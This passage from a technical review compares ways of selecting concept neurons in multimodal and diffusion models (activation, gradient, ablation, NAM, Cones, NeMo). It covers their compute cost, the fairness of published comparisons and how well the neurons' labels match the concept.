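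We therefore can't tell from this comparison how strongly direct contribution favours the final layer when researchers use it as intended. It probably does favour the higher layers, since Pan and colleagues also find most of their neurons there when they score the last position.

In Fang and colleagues' examples, all the methods pick neurons from similar layers. All 48 neurons in their two tables lie in layers 23 to 31, near the end of the network. The average layer is 28.4 for the gradient method, 27.3 for raw activation, 26.9 for the causal method and 26.1 for their own score. The gradient method picks slightly later layers than the others, which is the opposite of what Sato and Takagi found. But with only 12 neurons per method, the difference could easily be due to the choice of pictures.

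A method's layer preference also changes across models and targets. For general language modelling, Eswar and colleagues found that integrated gradients and relevance propagation both favour early to middle layers, while scores based on weight size favour late ones. For refusal on LLaMA-3.1-8B, integrated gradients favoured early layers and relevance propagation late ones, but on Qwen3-8B both favoured early layers. A control group of random neurons therefore has to match the layers of each selection separately, even when two selections come from the same family.

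## What does each family cost to run?

An activation score takes one run of the model per picture, while ablating every neuron in turn takes hundreds of thousands of runs. We can compare the methods by counting passes. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output, and a backward pass computes the gradient of one output by backpropagation.

The table gives the counts for one example and one target word in a model with $N$ neurons. The times are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where $N$ is 352,256, at an assumed 0.1 seconds per forward or backward pass. The last column uses 7,000 examples, the number of pictures that Wang and colleagues set aside for finding neurons.

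| Score | Passes per example | Time for one example | Time for 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation or direct contribution | 1 forward | 0.1 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.2 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, $m = 20$ steps, all neurons scaled together | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | 4 seconds | 7.8 hours |
| Ablation in groups of $g = 1{,}000$ | about $N/g + 1$ forward | 35 seconds | 2.9 days |
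| Ablation of one neuron at a time | $N + 1$ forward | 9.8 hours | 7.8 years |

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. Neuron scores don't need the weight gradients, so it's reasonable to count a backward pass as taking the same time as a forward pass.

Direct contribution takes hardly more computation than raw activation. For one target word, the vocabulary projections take about 1.4 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 4 trillion for a forward pass on 600 tokens. Fang and colleagues' rule about each neuron's top word takes more computation because it compares all the words in the vocabulary. With LLaVA's 32,000 tokens, that is about as much arithmetic as a dozen forward passes, but a researcher has to do it only once per model because the weights never change.

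Integrated gradients are practical only if many neurons share a path. Giving every neuron its own 20-step path would take about 16 days per example. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the compute for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for text models with 8 billion or more parameters, presumably because each component gets a separate path.

Grouped ablation takes more compute than it first appears to, because separating the members of a group requires redrawing the groups, and 100 redraws take about an hour per example.

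### When the pass counts mislead

The relative amount of computation each method needs depends on the number of target words. For a caption with five nouns, activation scores still need only one forward pass, because a pass over the finished caption gives the activations before each noun. Gradient scores need five backward passes, one per noun. Ablation needs no extra runs if the researcher switches each neuron off at every position, because each run then gives new scores for all five nouns.

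Ablation takes far more compute when each token position is scored separately. The 576 image patches produce about 203 million activations, and ablating them one by one would take 235 days for a single picture. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B, a large text model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Their gradient-based estimate of patching covers all of them with one backward pass and two forward passes, one of which is for the counterfactual prompt.

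For the last position, however, 9.8 hours is a large overestimate. Ablating a neuron there leaves all earlier positions unchanged, so a program can store their results and recompute only the last token. It can also skip the layers before the neuron. All 352,256 ablations then take about as much arithmetic as 300 full passes, or half a minute at the assumed speed. Real hardware would be slower, and the program would have to process hundreds of ablations at once. Still, ablating every neuron at the last position is feasible for a model of this size. The shortcut saves much less at the image patches, because changing one patch can affect every position after it.

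### Memory

A program that runs only a forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. If it also runs a backward pass, it has to keep those results in memory to compute the gradients.

For 600 tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the neuron activations take up about 0.4 GB at two bytes per number. Keeping both factors of the gated block as well brings this to about 1.3 GB, and the attention blocks add more. The weights take up about 14 GB, so the whole calculation should fit on a 24 GB GPU as long as the researcher turns off gradients for the weights, which would take up another 14 GB.

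Memory use grows with the number of tokens, so high-resolution pictures and long prompts can use too much memory. One remedy is to keep only some layers' results and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass. Activation scores avoid the problem because the last-position activations of all neurons take up only 0.7 MB per example.

### Measured times

Wang and colleagues timed HONES, their method of ranking neurons by disrupting attention heads, against two competitors on questions about pictures. QRNCA is the method based on integrated gradients, and group patching intervenes on several neurons at once. They ran ten trials of 200 examples on a Tesla V100 GPU and report the average seconds per example, with standard deviations:

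| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Group patching | 82.40 ± 5.60 | 106.20 ± 7.90 |
| QRNCA | 46.50 ± 3.45 | 53.80 ± 3.90 |
| HONES | 8.30 ± 0.50 | 10.15 ± 0.65 |

HONES is about ten times as fast as group patching and more than five times as fast as QRNCA. But it first has to find the important attention heads, and Wang and colleagues don't state whether their timings include that search.

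The 8.3 seconds per example almost certainly excludes the search for routing heads. Once the heads are known, HONES needs 31 forward passes per example on LLaVA-1.5-7B, one normal run and one for each of the 30 heads. That makes 0.27 seconds per pass, which is plausible for a V100. The search has to test all 1,024 heads, so if the 8.3 seconds included a full search on every example, each pass would have taken about 8 milliseconds. Even at its theoretical maximum speed, a V100 needs about 60 milliseconds for a pass of this size, or 30 if it skips the layers before the replaced head. Wang and colleagues also write that HONES needs a constant number of extra passes "once key routing heads are identified", and they list the compute needed for head ablations as a limitation.

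At 0.27 seconds per pass, the search for heads would take about 275 seconds per example, more than three times as long as group patching. Wang and colleagues used their 7,000 discovery pictures to find both heads and neurons. If they tested every head on every picture, the head search took around 22 days of V100 time per task, while scoring the neurons took 16 hours. Skipping earlier layers could roughly halve the search time.

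A researcher could reduce this time by finding the heads on a small sample. Searching for heads on 200 examples and scoring neurons on 7,000 takes about 16 seconds per example in total, which is still faster than QRNCA and group patching. Whether HONES is the fastest of the three therefore depends on how often the researcher reuses the heads.

The comparison also has no activation baseline. HONES computes the direct contributions 31 times per example, so computing them once should take about 0.27 seconds, roughly a thirtieth of the time HONES takes. Wang and colleagues timed both their own method and its competitors, so an independent replication would be useful. For example, the group-patching time depends mostly on the size of the groups. If each group-patching pass also took 0.27 seconds, 82.4 seconds would allow about 300 passes, which implies groups of more than 1,000 neurons.

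### The case against gradients

Fang and colleagues name inefficiency as one of three problems in attributing multimodal outputs to neurons, and they designed their activation-based score to solve it. They list the GPUs they used, which have 24, 40 and 80 GB of memory, but give no running times for any method. They still answer yes on their conference's checklist to whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources, including execution time.

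Their objection about compute is strong against ablating neurons one at a time, but weak against gradient × activation, which needs only one additional backward pass. For integrated gradients and the causal method, they also tested versions that use less compute by having many neurons share a perturbation. The poor label scores they report come from these versions, not from the full methods whose compute they object to. For generated images, their own method also needs gradients, because it traces the picture back through the image generator.

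The published version of Pan, Cao and colleagues' paper, *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2024), also presents avoiding "costly gradient computation" as an advantage. Going by the pass counts, avoiding gradients saves about 11 minutes on 7,000 pictures. If the gradient-free score is less faithful, that saving seems too small to justify choosing it. Avoiding gradients matters more when memory is short or the software that runs the model doesn't support backward passes.

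### Screening first, intervening later

A practical compromise is to rank all neurons with a score that takes little compute, then intervene only on those at the top. Ranking by gradient × activation and then ablating the top 1,000 neurons one at a time takes about 100 seconds per example at the assumed speed. Kramár and colleagues work in this order and call the second step verification. It removes false positives, but it can't recover a neuron that the first step ranked too low to be tested.

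Gradient-based estimates of patching effects can be quite inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares them with measured effects for the connections between components in a text model and reports an $R^2$ of only 0.27, so the estimates explain about a quarter of the variation. The line of best fit has a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as the estimates being about twice the measured effects. But a weak correlation also flattens the line. If the estimates and measured effects have the same spread, the slope equals the correlation, which is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$ here. The slope therefore gives little evidence of a general overestimate.

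Besides saturation, Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation as a cause of missed components. Suppose a neuron directly adds 10 points to the score for "horse" and removes 9 through later layers, so ablating it lowers the score by 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 11%, the neuron's estimated effect is almost zero. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the estimates. This takes 32 backward passes for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 3 seconds.

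Zhang and Wang suggest flagging unreliable estimates instead. For a neuron that the researcher sets to zero, their reliability score compares the first two terms of the Taylor expansion:

$$R_k = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\, a_k^2\, \dfrac{\partial^2 y_t}{\partial a_k^2}\right|}{\left|a_k\, \dfrac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k}\right|}$$

If $R_k$ is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The second derivative has to include the response of later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly correlates with the curvature of the whole network, and that correcting the estimates with the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750%.

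Calculating the full second derivative takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, and the algorithm handles only one component at a time. Ablating a neuron takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so for a short list of neurons, ablation is better than correcting the gradient estimates.

### What a two-stage filter can lose

Sato and Takagi first filter neurons by how much their activation drops when the object is removed and by gradient × activation. They then add noise to the remaining neurons and check whether the object disappears from the caption.

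Selecting the neurons takes two forward passes per picture, one for each version, and one backward pass, or 27 seconds for all 90 pictures at the assumed speed. The noise tests take far longer. Sato and Takagi use three noise levels with ten random draws each, and describe generating captions for the whole dataset. If they tested all 90 groups of neurons on all 90 pictures, each method required 243,000 captions, which would take almost three days at one second per caption.

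The activation filter doesn't save any computing time, because one backward pass scores all the neurons anyway. Besides the neurons that support every caption, it can also remove neurons that matter for the object:

- A neuron with small activations can have a large effect. Sato and Takagi require a drop of more than 1.0 for their horse example. If a neuron's activation falls from 0.6 to 0 and its slope is 5, it contributes about 3 points to "horse", but it fails the filter.
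- A neuron may respond to both the horse and the saddle. If the saddle remains in the edited picture, its activation may hardly change.
- A neuron may be active only at the last position, after "riding a". The filter looks only at the image patches.
- A neuron's activation may rise when the horse disappears. If its output weights suppress "horse", it is relevant to the concept, but the filter keeps only drops.

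Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each picture. In the examples they list, the required drop ranges from 0.8 for an umbrella to 2.5 for a banana. Their method can use a picture only if the original caption mentions the object and the caption of the edited picture does not. This excludes, for example, a picture that the model still captions with "horse" because a saddle and reins are still visible.

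Combining several screens reduces the risk of missing neurons. For example, a researcher could take the top 500 neurons by direct contribution and the top 500 by gradient × activation, then individually ablate every neuron on either list, up to 1,000 in total. In the small network from the previous section, direct contribution would add the redundant neurons E and F to the list. Ablating them one at a time would drop them from the list again, so the researcher also has to ablate neurons in groups.

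Neurons that didn't make the list are also worth testing. If we ablate 300 of them at random and none has a large effect, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rest do, but 1% of 351,000 neurons is still 3,500. Patching random groups, as Kramár and colleagues do, covers many more neurons per run. With groups of 1,000, 352 runs cover all the unlisted neurons, although opposite effects within a group can cancel out.

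## How are neurons chosen when the output is an image?

Gradient and causal scores need a target number. For a word, the obvious target is the score $y_t$ of its token, and the token's unembedding row $u_t$ gives the direction in the last hidden state $h^L$ that raises that score. An image has no equivalent score or direction. Stable Diffusion typically produces 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, and none of them represents "dog".

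The sum of an image's pixel values measures brightness, so scoring neurons by their effect on that sum would give a high score to a neuron that lightens the sky. A generated dog also usually comes with surroundings such as a lawn, and a score for the whole image gives credit to neurons that helped produce the grass. In a caption, "dog" and "lawn" are separate tokens with separate scores.

### From the dog's pixels to the neurons

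Fang and colleagues designed their method, which they call NAM, to keep the dog apart from the lawn. In GILL, it works backwards from the picture to the language model:

1. GILL generates a picture of a dog, and the segmentation model EVA-02 marks the region that shows it.
2. A tool called Diffusers-Interpret estimates how much each dimension of $h^L$ matters to that region. NAM rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a relevance $r_j$ for each dimension $j$.
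3. NAM multiplies each neuron's activation by its output weights and weights the result by these relevances:

$$s_k^l = a_k^l \sum_j r_j\, w_{k,j}^l$$

This is the direct contribution score with the relevances in place of $u_t$. As it does for words, NAM then combines this score with raw activation. If a neuron's final score comes from raw activation, the segmentation has no effect on it, because the activation is the same whether the neuron helps to draw the dog or the lawn.

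Here is an invented example with a hidden state of three dimensions, whose relevances to the dog are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Neuron | Activation | Output weights | Score with the dog's relevances | Score with every relevance set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| Q | 3 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 | 3.0 |

Neuron Q adds more to the hidden state, but mostly in dimensions that have little to do with the dog, so P ranks first once the relevances are taken into account.

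A drawback of the rescaling is that relevances are never negative. An unembedding row has negative entries too, so a neuron's score rises when it lowers a dimension that should be low. Suppose the dog becomes clearer when dimension 1 rises and when dimension 2 falls, by equal amounts. A neuron that does both is ideal. If NAM rescales the sizes of the effects, both dimensions get the same relevance and the neuron's two contributions cancel out. If it shifts the whole scale upwards instead, only the contribution from dimension 1 counts towards the neuron's score.

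The relevances also depend on the random noise Stable Diffusion starts from, since the same hidden state can lead to different pictures. Averaging the relevances over several pictures would make the ranking less dependent on any single picture.

Only the step from $h^L$ to the neurons avoids gradients. Diffusers-Interpret computes gradients through the diffusion model, and Fang and colleagues apply the same strategy to the projector that connects the diffusion model to the language model. Continuing the backward pass from $h^L$ to the neurons would take little additional computation.

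### An uneven comparison

To compare NAM with other methods on pictures, Fang and colleagues had to adapt scores designed for words. They write out the image version only for the plain gradient:

$$s_k^l = \sum_j 1\cdot\frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial a_k^l}$$

The sum is implicit in the paper's notation, and every dimension of the hidden state gets a weight of 1. The paper doesn't mention segmentation for the baselines, and the formula has no term for it. The formula uses nothing computed after $h^L$, so it would have selected the same neurons even if Stable Diffusion had turned the same hidden state into an empty lawn.

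They say they adapted all the baselines to images. For the causal baseline, the equivalent would be to add noise to the activations and sum the changes over all dimensions of $h^L$. A neuron that raises one dimension by 1 and lowers another by 1 would then score zero, even if it changed the picture a lot.

The image half of the comparison can't show that an activation-based score selects better neurons than a gradient or an intervention, because NAM used information about where the dog was and the gradient baseline, at least as written, did not. A fairer test would give the baselines the same relevances $r_j$, for example by ranking neurons by $\sum_j r_j\, \partial h_j^L / \partial a_k^l$. This would take one more backward pass per picture, since the relevances are already computed.

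### Do words and pictures use the same neurons?

If a model had a single set of dog neurons, the text neurons and image neurons for "dog" should largely overlap. Fang and colleagues tested this by giving GILL 1,000 photos from the COCO dataset and asking it to generate a similar picture for each. They selected the top 100, 300 and 600 neurons for text output and for image output. For each layer, they plotted how many neurons appeared on both lists and how many appeared on at least one.

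The lists overlap only partly. The paper's text gives no counts, but even a modest overlap would be far more than chance. GILL's language model has about half a million neurons, so two random lists of 600 would share fewer than one on average. In two of the paper's six worked examples, the horse and a bike, NAM ranks the same neuron first for both the word and the picture.

They conclude that the critical neurons are specific to a modality even when the concept is the same. But there are at least two other reasons why the lists could differ:

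- **The scores differ.** For words, NAM gives a neuron credit only for the word it promotes most. For pictures it has no such rule, and it uses relevances instead of an unembedding row.
- **The activations may come from different positions.** GILL writes the word "dog" at one point in the sequence and passes a hidden state to the image generator at another. Raw activation has no target, so it can pick different neurons only if the activations differ. It nevertheless ranks a different neuron first for the word and the picture in all six examples.

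A control would compare the text neurons for "dog" in two different captions. If those lists overlapped no more than the text and image lists do, the difference between the text and image lists would have little to do with modality. The paper's closest measurement is the share of neurons that appear in all ten runs for the same concept. That isn't comparable with the overlap of two lists, because the share shrinks as more runs are included. If each neuron had an independent 90% chance of appearing in each run, only 35% would appear in all ten.

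Fang and colleagues also find that text and image neurons both lie mostly in the middle and upper layers, and suggest that the model may form a concept at the same stage whether it is producing text or an image. The similarity may partly result from scoring neurons by direct contribution, which tends to favour later layers for both kinds of output.

### Newer models

Fang and colleagues tested only GILL and NExT-GPT, both from 2023. No published study appears to have repeated the overlap test on the unified models of 2025 and 2026, which interpret and generate pictures in one system. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) groups these models by architecture, and the test would differ between groups.

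In **shallow fusion** models such as OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image, a vision-language model passes hidden states to a separate diffusion model. This design is close to GILL's, so NAM should work on these models with few changes.

Autoregressive models such as Chameleon and Emu3 produce pictures as sequences of tokens, as they do text. Each image token has its own score, so researchers can apply the direct contribution formula without tracing back through an image generator. They could segment a picture of a dog and add up the scores for the tokens in the dog's region. But these tokens don't stand for concepts, and one that encodes a patch of brown fur might also appear in a picture of a horse.

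In **deep fusion** models such as BAGEL, one transformer processes text and images but predicts the image by diffusion. BAGEL's transformer has separate feed-forward blocks for the image it is generating, so image neurons selected in those blocks can't also be text neurons.

The closest recent work studies whole layers or model behaviour rather than individual neurons. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) uses BAGEL, Janus-Pro and two other models to study how deep a new concept has to enter a unified model to be usable across tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether such models are consistent across tasks, and describes it as unclear whether a shared representation makes them consistent.

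### Neurons inside a diffusion model

NAM selects neurons in the language model, but the image generator has neurons too. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which compute a key and a value for each prompt token. The key determines the token's attention weight at each part of the image, and the value is the information that part receives from the token.

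Each neuron has a new activation at every denoising step, so anyone ranking neurons must also decide how to handle the steps. Researchers also use "neuron" more loosely in image generation. The closest match to a language model's feed-forward neurons is in methods for erasing concepts. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All score individual weights in the second linear layer of the feed-forward block, which holds the neurons' output weights. They compare each weight's contribution with and without the concept in the prompt. *ActErase* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose feed-forward activations, then replaces them with values from an unrelated prompt.

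### A gradient example: Cones

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) wanted Stable Diffusion v1.4 to draw a particular subject, such as a specific cat, from a few photos. Their "concept neurons" are single weights in the key and value matrices of the attention layers.

They get a single target number by using a loss $\mathcal{L}$ instead of the picture. It measures how badly the model removes noise from photos of the cat, plus a similar error on pictures of other cats, so that the model doesn't forget what cats in general look like. The score of a weight $\theta$ is

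$$\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

which is gradient × activation with a weight in place of the activation. If it is positive, shrinking the weight slightly lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues add up this score over several steps, shrinking the weights a little each time, and select the weights whose total exceeds a threshold.

To check the selection, the researchers set the selected weights to zero, and the model then draws the cat. In the usual ablation test, removing neurons should instead make the concept disappear. Here, the selected weights had been preventing the model from drawing this particular cat, which it presumably had never learned to draw.

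The method also resembles training. The faster version that Liu and colleagues use in practice gives each weight a scaling factor, adjusts the factors by gradient descent to lower the loss, and switches off the weights whose factors fall furthest. Its success shows that deleting weights can teach the model a new subject, but gives little evidence that the model stores subjects in those weights.

Cones uses about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers for one subject. Its pictures resemble the subject about as closely as those from DreamBooth, which retrains the whole model, with similarity scores of 0.725 for Cones and 0.731 for DreamBooth. With four subjects in one picture, Cones does better, scoring 0.653 against 0.597. These comparisons show that Cones is useful for customising a model, but a test of how well it selects weights would compare switching off the selected weights with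 switching off random ones.

Liu and colleagues also report that a cat and a wooden pot share 2.42% of their selected weights in one layer, and describe them as well disentangled. But two random selections of 1.3% of the weights would share about 0.7% of their combined total. The cat and the pot therefore share more weights than chance would predict, unless the selection in that layer is unusually dense.

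*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) takes the gradient of a different target, the CLIP score between the concept's prompt and the generated picture. With "dog" as the prompt, this score should depend more on the dog than on the lawn, even without segmentation.

### Activation first, then intervention: NeMo

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) looked for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 captions known to trigger copies, some exact and others matching only the general composition of the original. A neuron here is one output of a value layer in cross-attention.

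Their target number relies on a memorised caption leading to the same picture from any starting noise. They run a single denoising step from ten different starting points and measure how similar the predicted changes are. They count the caption as memorised if the highest similarity between any two exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 other captions. The test is fast because it never generates a finished picture.

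The method, NeMo, first selects candidates by how unusual their activations are:

$$z_k^l = \frac{a_k^l - \mu_k^l}{\sigma_k^l}$$

Here $a_k^l$ is the neuron's average absolute activation over the caption's tokens, and $\mu_k^l$ and $\sigma_k^l$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation on ordinary captions. NeMo switches off all neurons whose activation is more than 5 standard deviations from its mean. If the caption still counts as memorised, NeMo lowers this limit by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer to the set it switches off, and tries again.

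Most of these candidates are unnecessary, so NeMo switches them back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time, while keeping the other candidates off. If the copying doesn't return, NeMo leaves those neurons on and removes them from the list.

Switching neurons back on can identify redundant neurons that single ablation misses. If either of two neurons is enough to trigger the copy, turning on either one while the other is off brings the copy back, so NeMo keeps both. But if the copy needs both neurons together, NeMo drops whichever it tests first, because the copy doesn't return while the other is still off. The neuron it identifies as responsible therefore depends on the order of testing.

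For captions that trigger exact copies, NeMo selected a median of 4 neurons, compared with 26.5 before the refinement, and one neuron was enough for 28 captions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity to the original image from 0.83 to 0.09, where values above 0.7 usually indicate a copy. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Hintersdorf and colleagues used different starting noise for selection and evaluation.

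### The same image through another door

Several of the same researchers later tested whether the copies were really gone. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, switched off the selected neurons, then adjusted the numerical representation of the caption for 50 steps to bring the image back. They also tested Wanda, which scores weights in the second feed-forward layer by the size of the weight times the size of its input activation. The table shows the share of images that the model still copied in at least one of ten attempts:

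| Model and captions | Original caption | Adjusted caption |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, NeMo's neurons off | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, Wanda's weights off | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model had not memorised, nothing off | 0% | 0% |

The last row is important because the same procedure can force the model to draw almost any image if it runs for more than 500 steps, ten times as many as in the test.

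So NeMo's neurons are a faithful selection for the original caption, but not for the image. They carry the signal from that caption to the parts of the model that generate the image, and other inputs can reach those parts without passing through these neurons. Hintersdorf and colleagues had written that these neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also started from 100 random representations and adjusted each until it produced the same image. The weights selected for these representations overlapped about as much as those selected for captions of different images. For NeMo, the overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it selects most of its neurons. The overlap was above 0.8 in the other layers, but a layer where NeMo selected nothing counted as perfect agreement.

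This result is about memorised images, and a concept such as "dog" may behave differently. It is still a reason to test image neurons on several prompts, because neurons that matter for "a dog on a lawn" may not matter for "a puppy asleep in a basket".

### Causal tests of larger parts

No published study appears to rank the individual neurons of a diffusion model purely by intervention. Time is one obstacle, since testing 10,000 neurons with ten pictures each, at two seconds per picture, would take more than two days for a single prompt. NeMo avoids most of this time by first reducing the number of neurons to test and by stopping after one denoising step.

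Causal studies of image generators therefore mostly examine parts larger than neurons. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) ranks whole blocks by how much a concept's tokens in the prompt contribute to each block's attention output. To check the ranking, it gives the top blocks a prompt without the concept while the other blocks still receive the original prompt. If the concept disappears from the image, the model needed those blocks to read the concept from the prompt.

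*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) works at a finer scale, in models that predict a picture at one resolution after another. It ranks combinations of layer, resolution and position by attention, then intervenes on the top 5%. Over 500 prompts, this lowered the CLIP score for the target concept from 0.284 to 0.185, nearly the same drop as a brute-force search produced. Intervening on a random 5% reduced the concept only slightly but damaged the rest of the picture, lowering the background's score from 0.312 to 0.264. Attention ranking is a good substitute for the longer search here, although it selects combinations of layer, resolution and position rather than neurons.

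Some researchers doubt that neurons are the right unit for image generators. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that a single neuron often encodes several concepts, so removing it also harms unrelated ones. It proposes instead using features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active components. As evidence against neurons, it cites the fact that existing erasure methods often reduce image quality. But Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 neurons selected by NeMo with hardly any loss of quality on ordinary captions, so the damage may depend on which neurons a method selects.

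## Do the selected neurons' labels match the concept?

A selection for "horse" has a good semantic match if the selected neurons' labels are about horses. The match depends on how we select the neurons and on how we label them, because one neuron can have two quite different labels that are both accurate.

### Two labels for one neuron

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label features in a text model. A feature can be a single neuron or a direction in activation space that combines several neurons. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Its input label would be something like "business competition" and its output label "war". Together, the labels suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war"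 and "bidding war". If a researcher had selected it for the concept "war", only the output label would count as a match.

**Output labels** usually come from the vocabulary projection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes a description. Including the lowest tokens helps when a neuron's activation is negative, because the neuron then promotes those tokens.

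The vocabulary projection ignores later layers, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also test a method, TokenChange, that accounts for them. It fixes the feature at a high value, runs the model on 32 short random prompts, and finds the tokens whose scores change most on average. Neuron C in the small network above has a vocabulary projection of zero on "horse", but TokenChange could still label it "horse", because amplifying C activates the later neuron that raises the word's score.

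**Input labels** come from the samples that activate a neuron. Xu and colleagues produce and test them in three steps:

1. An explainer, GPT-4o, receives five of the neuron's top samples and describes in one sentence what the neuron looks for. Each text token comes with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and each picture is clearest where the neuron is most active.
2. A simulator receives the description and a new sample, and predicts the neuron's activations. For text, GPT-4o predicts a number for each token. For pictures, the segmentation model Grounded SAM 2 marks the region that fits the description. Patches inside it get a 1 and all others get a 0.
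3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Marking where a neuron fires in the pictures can change its label. For one neuron, GPT-4o produced the label "indoor settings or rooms" when given five plain pictures, and "lamps" when given the same pictures with the activations marked.

The average scores are low, at 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for neurons that respond to both. A correlation of 0.16 means the prediction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in activation. Part of the problem is that the visual simulator predicts only 0 or 1, so even a perfect description can't reproduce the activations of a neuron that fires at 9 on the horse's head and at 3 on its legs. But for visual neurons, descriptions based on five random samples scored 0.140, so choosing the top samples helped very little.

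All the test samples came from the 20 that activate the neuron most, so the score measures only whether the description predicts where the neuron fires within those pictures. A neuron labeled "lamps" could score well even if it doesn't fire for most lamps in other pictures.

### Which label suits which selection method?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both kinds of label in two ways. For the input test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. For the output test, they amplify the feature and two random ones, and a judge model picks which of the three sets of generated text fits the label. A label would pass the input test about half the time by chance and the output test a third of the time.

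For feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, input labels passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from the vocabulary projection. The order reversed on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, projection labels passed it 56.5% of the time and input labels 49.2%. TokenChange labels passed 54.9% of the time, about as often as projection labels. These are both text models, but the reason for the difference should apply to multimodal models too.

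Raw activation selects neurons by what makes them fire, so an input label suits it best. Direct contribution selects neurons by the word they promote through the residual stream, and the vocabulary projection describes that word. Gradient and causal methods also count effects through later layers, so TokenChange would suit them better. The published comparisons nevertheless use the vocabulary projection for every selection method.

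### The comparison of all three families

Fang and colleagues appear to have published the only direct comparison of labels from all three families in multimodal models. They tested six baselines and their own method, NAM, on GILL and NExT-GPT, using 500 photos from COCO. They labelled the selected neurons by vocabulary projection and measured how well the labels fit the pictures with CLIPScore. The table compares text neurons with the input photo and image neurons with the generated picture:

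| Selection method | GILL, text neurons | GILL, image neurons | NExT-GPT, text neurons | NExT-GPT, image neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with noise | 0.264 | 0.219 | 0.258 | 0.210 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.239 | 0.235 | 0.228 | 0.242 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.425 | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.386 |
| Raw activation | 0.556 | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.564 |
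| Direct contribution | 0.543 | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.583 |
| NAM | 0.562 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.585 |

The three activation-based methods score much higher than the others in every column. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the labels with captions instead of pictures. On BLEURT, a measure trained to predict human ratings of text, the labels of GILL's text neurons scored 0.148 with NAM, 0.139 with raw activation, 0.072 with gradient × activation and 0.040 with the causal baseline.

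NAM's lead is much less convincing. NAM combines raw activation and direct contribution, and beats the better of the two by 0.006, 0.012, 0.007 and 0.002 in the four columns. The reported spread of its scores is about ±0.05. If that is the standard deviation across 500 photos, some of these leads may be real but too small to matter. If it is the variation between repeated runs, they could easily be due to chance. When Fang and colleagues used GPT-written captions as the reference, raw activation beat NAM on one measure, MoverScore, for GILL's text neurons (0.623 to 0.618) and tied with it in NExT-GPT.

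The table also has no row for random neurons, so we don't know what score an irrelevant label would get. That score may be quite high, since pairing the labels with the wrong images lowered the CLIPScore only slightly in Schwettmann and colleagues' captioning model.

### How much of the result is built in?

Suppose we rank neurons only by their vocabulary projection on "horse", $u_t \cdot w_k$, and ignore their activations. This ranking doesn't depend on the picture, but it would do extremely well on a test of whether the labels match "horse", because the same projections produce the labels.

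Direct contribution multiplies this projection by the activation, so it has much of the same advantage. Fang and colleagues leave direct contribution out of their table of example neurons because of this overlap, but keep it in the tables of label scores, where the overlap makes the comparison circular. NAM also has the advantage because of its top-word rule.

But circularity can't explain all of the label matches. Raw activation uses neither the vocabulary projection nor the target word, yet it scores 0.556 for GILL's text neurons, slightly above direct contribution. This is the most informative row in the table because the selection method gives the neurons no built-in reason to have matching labels.

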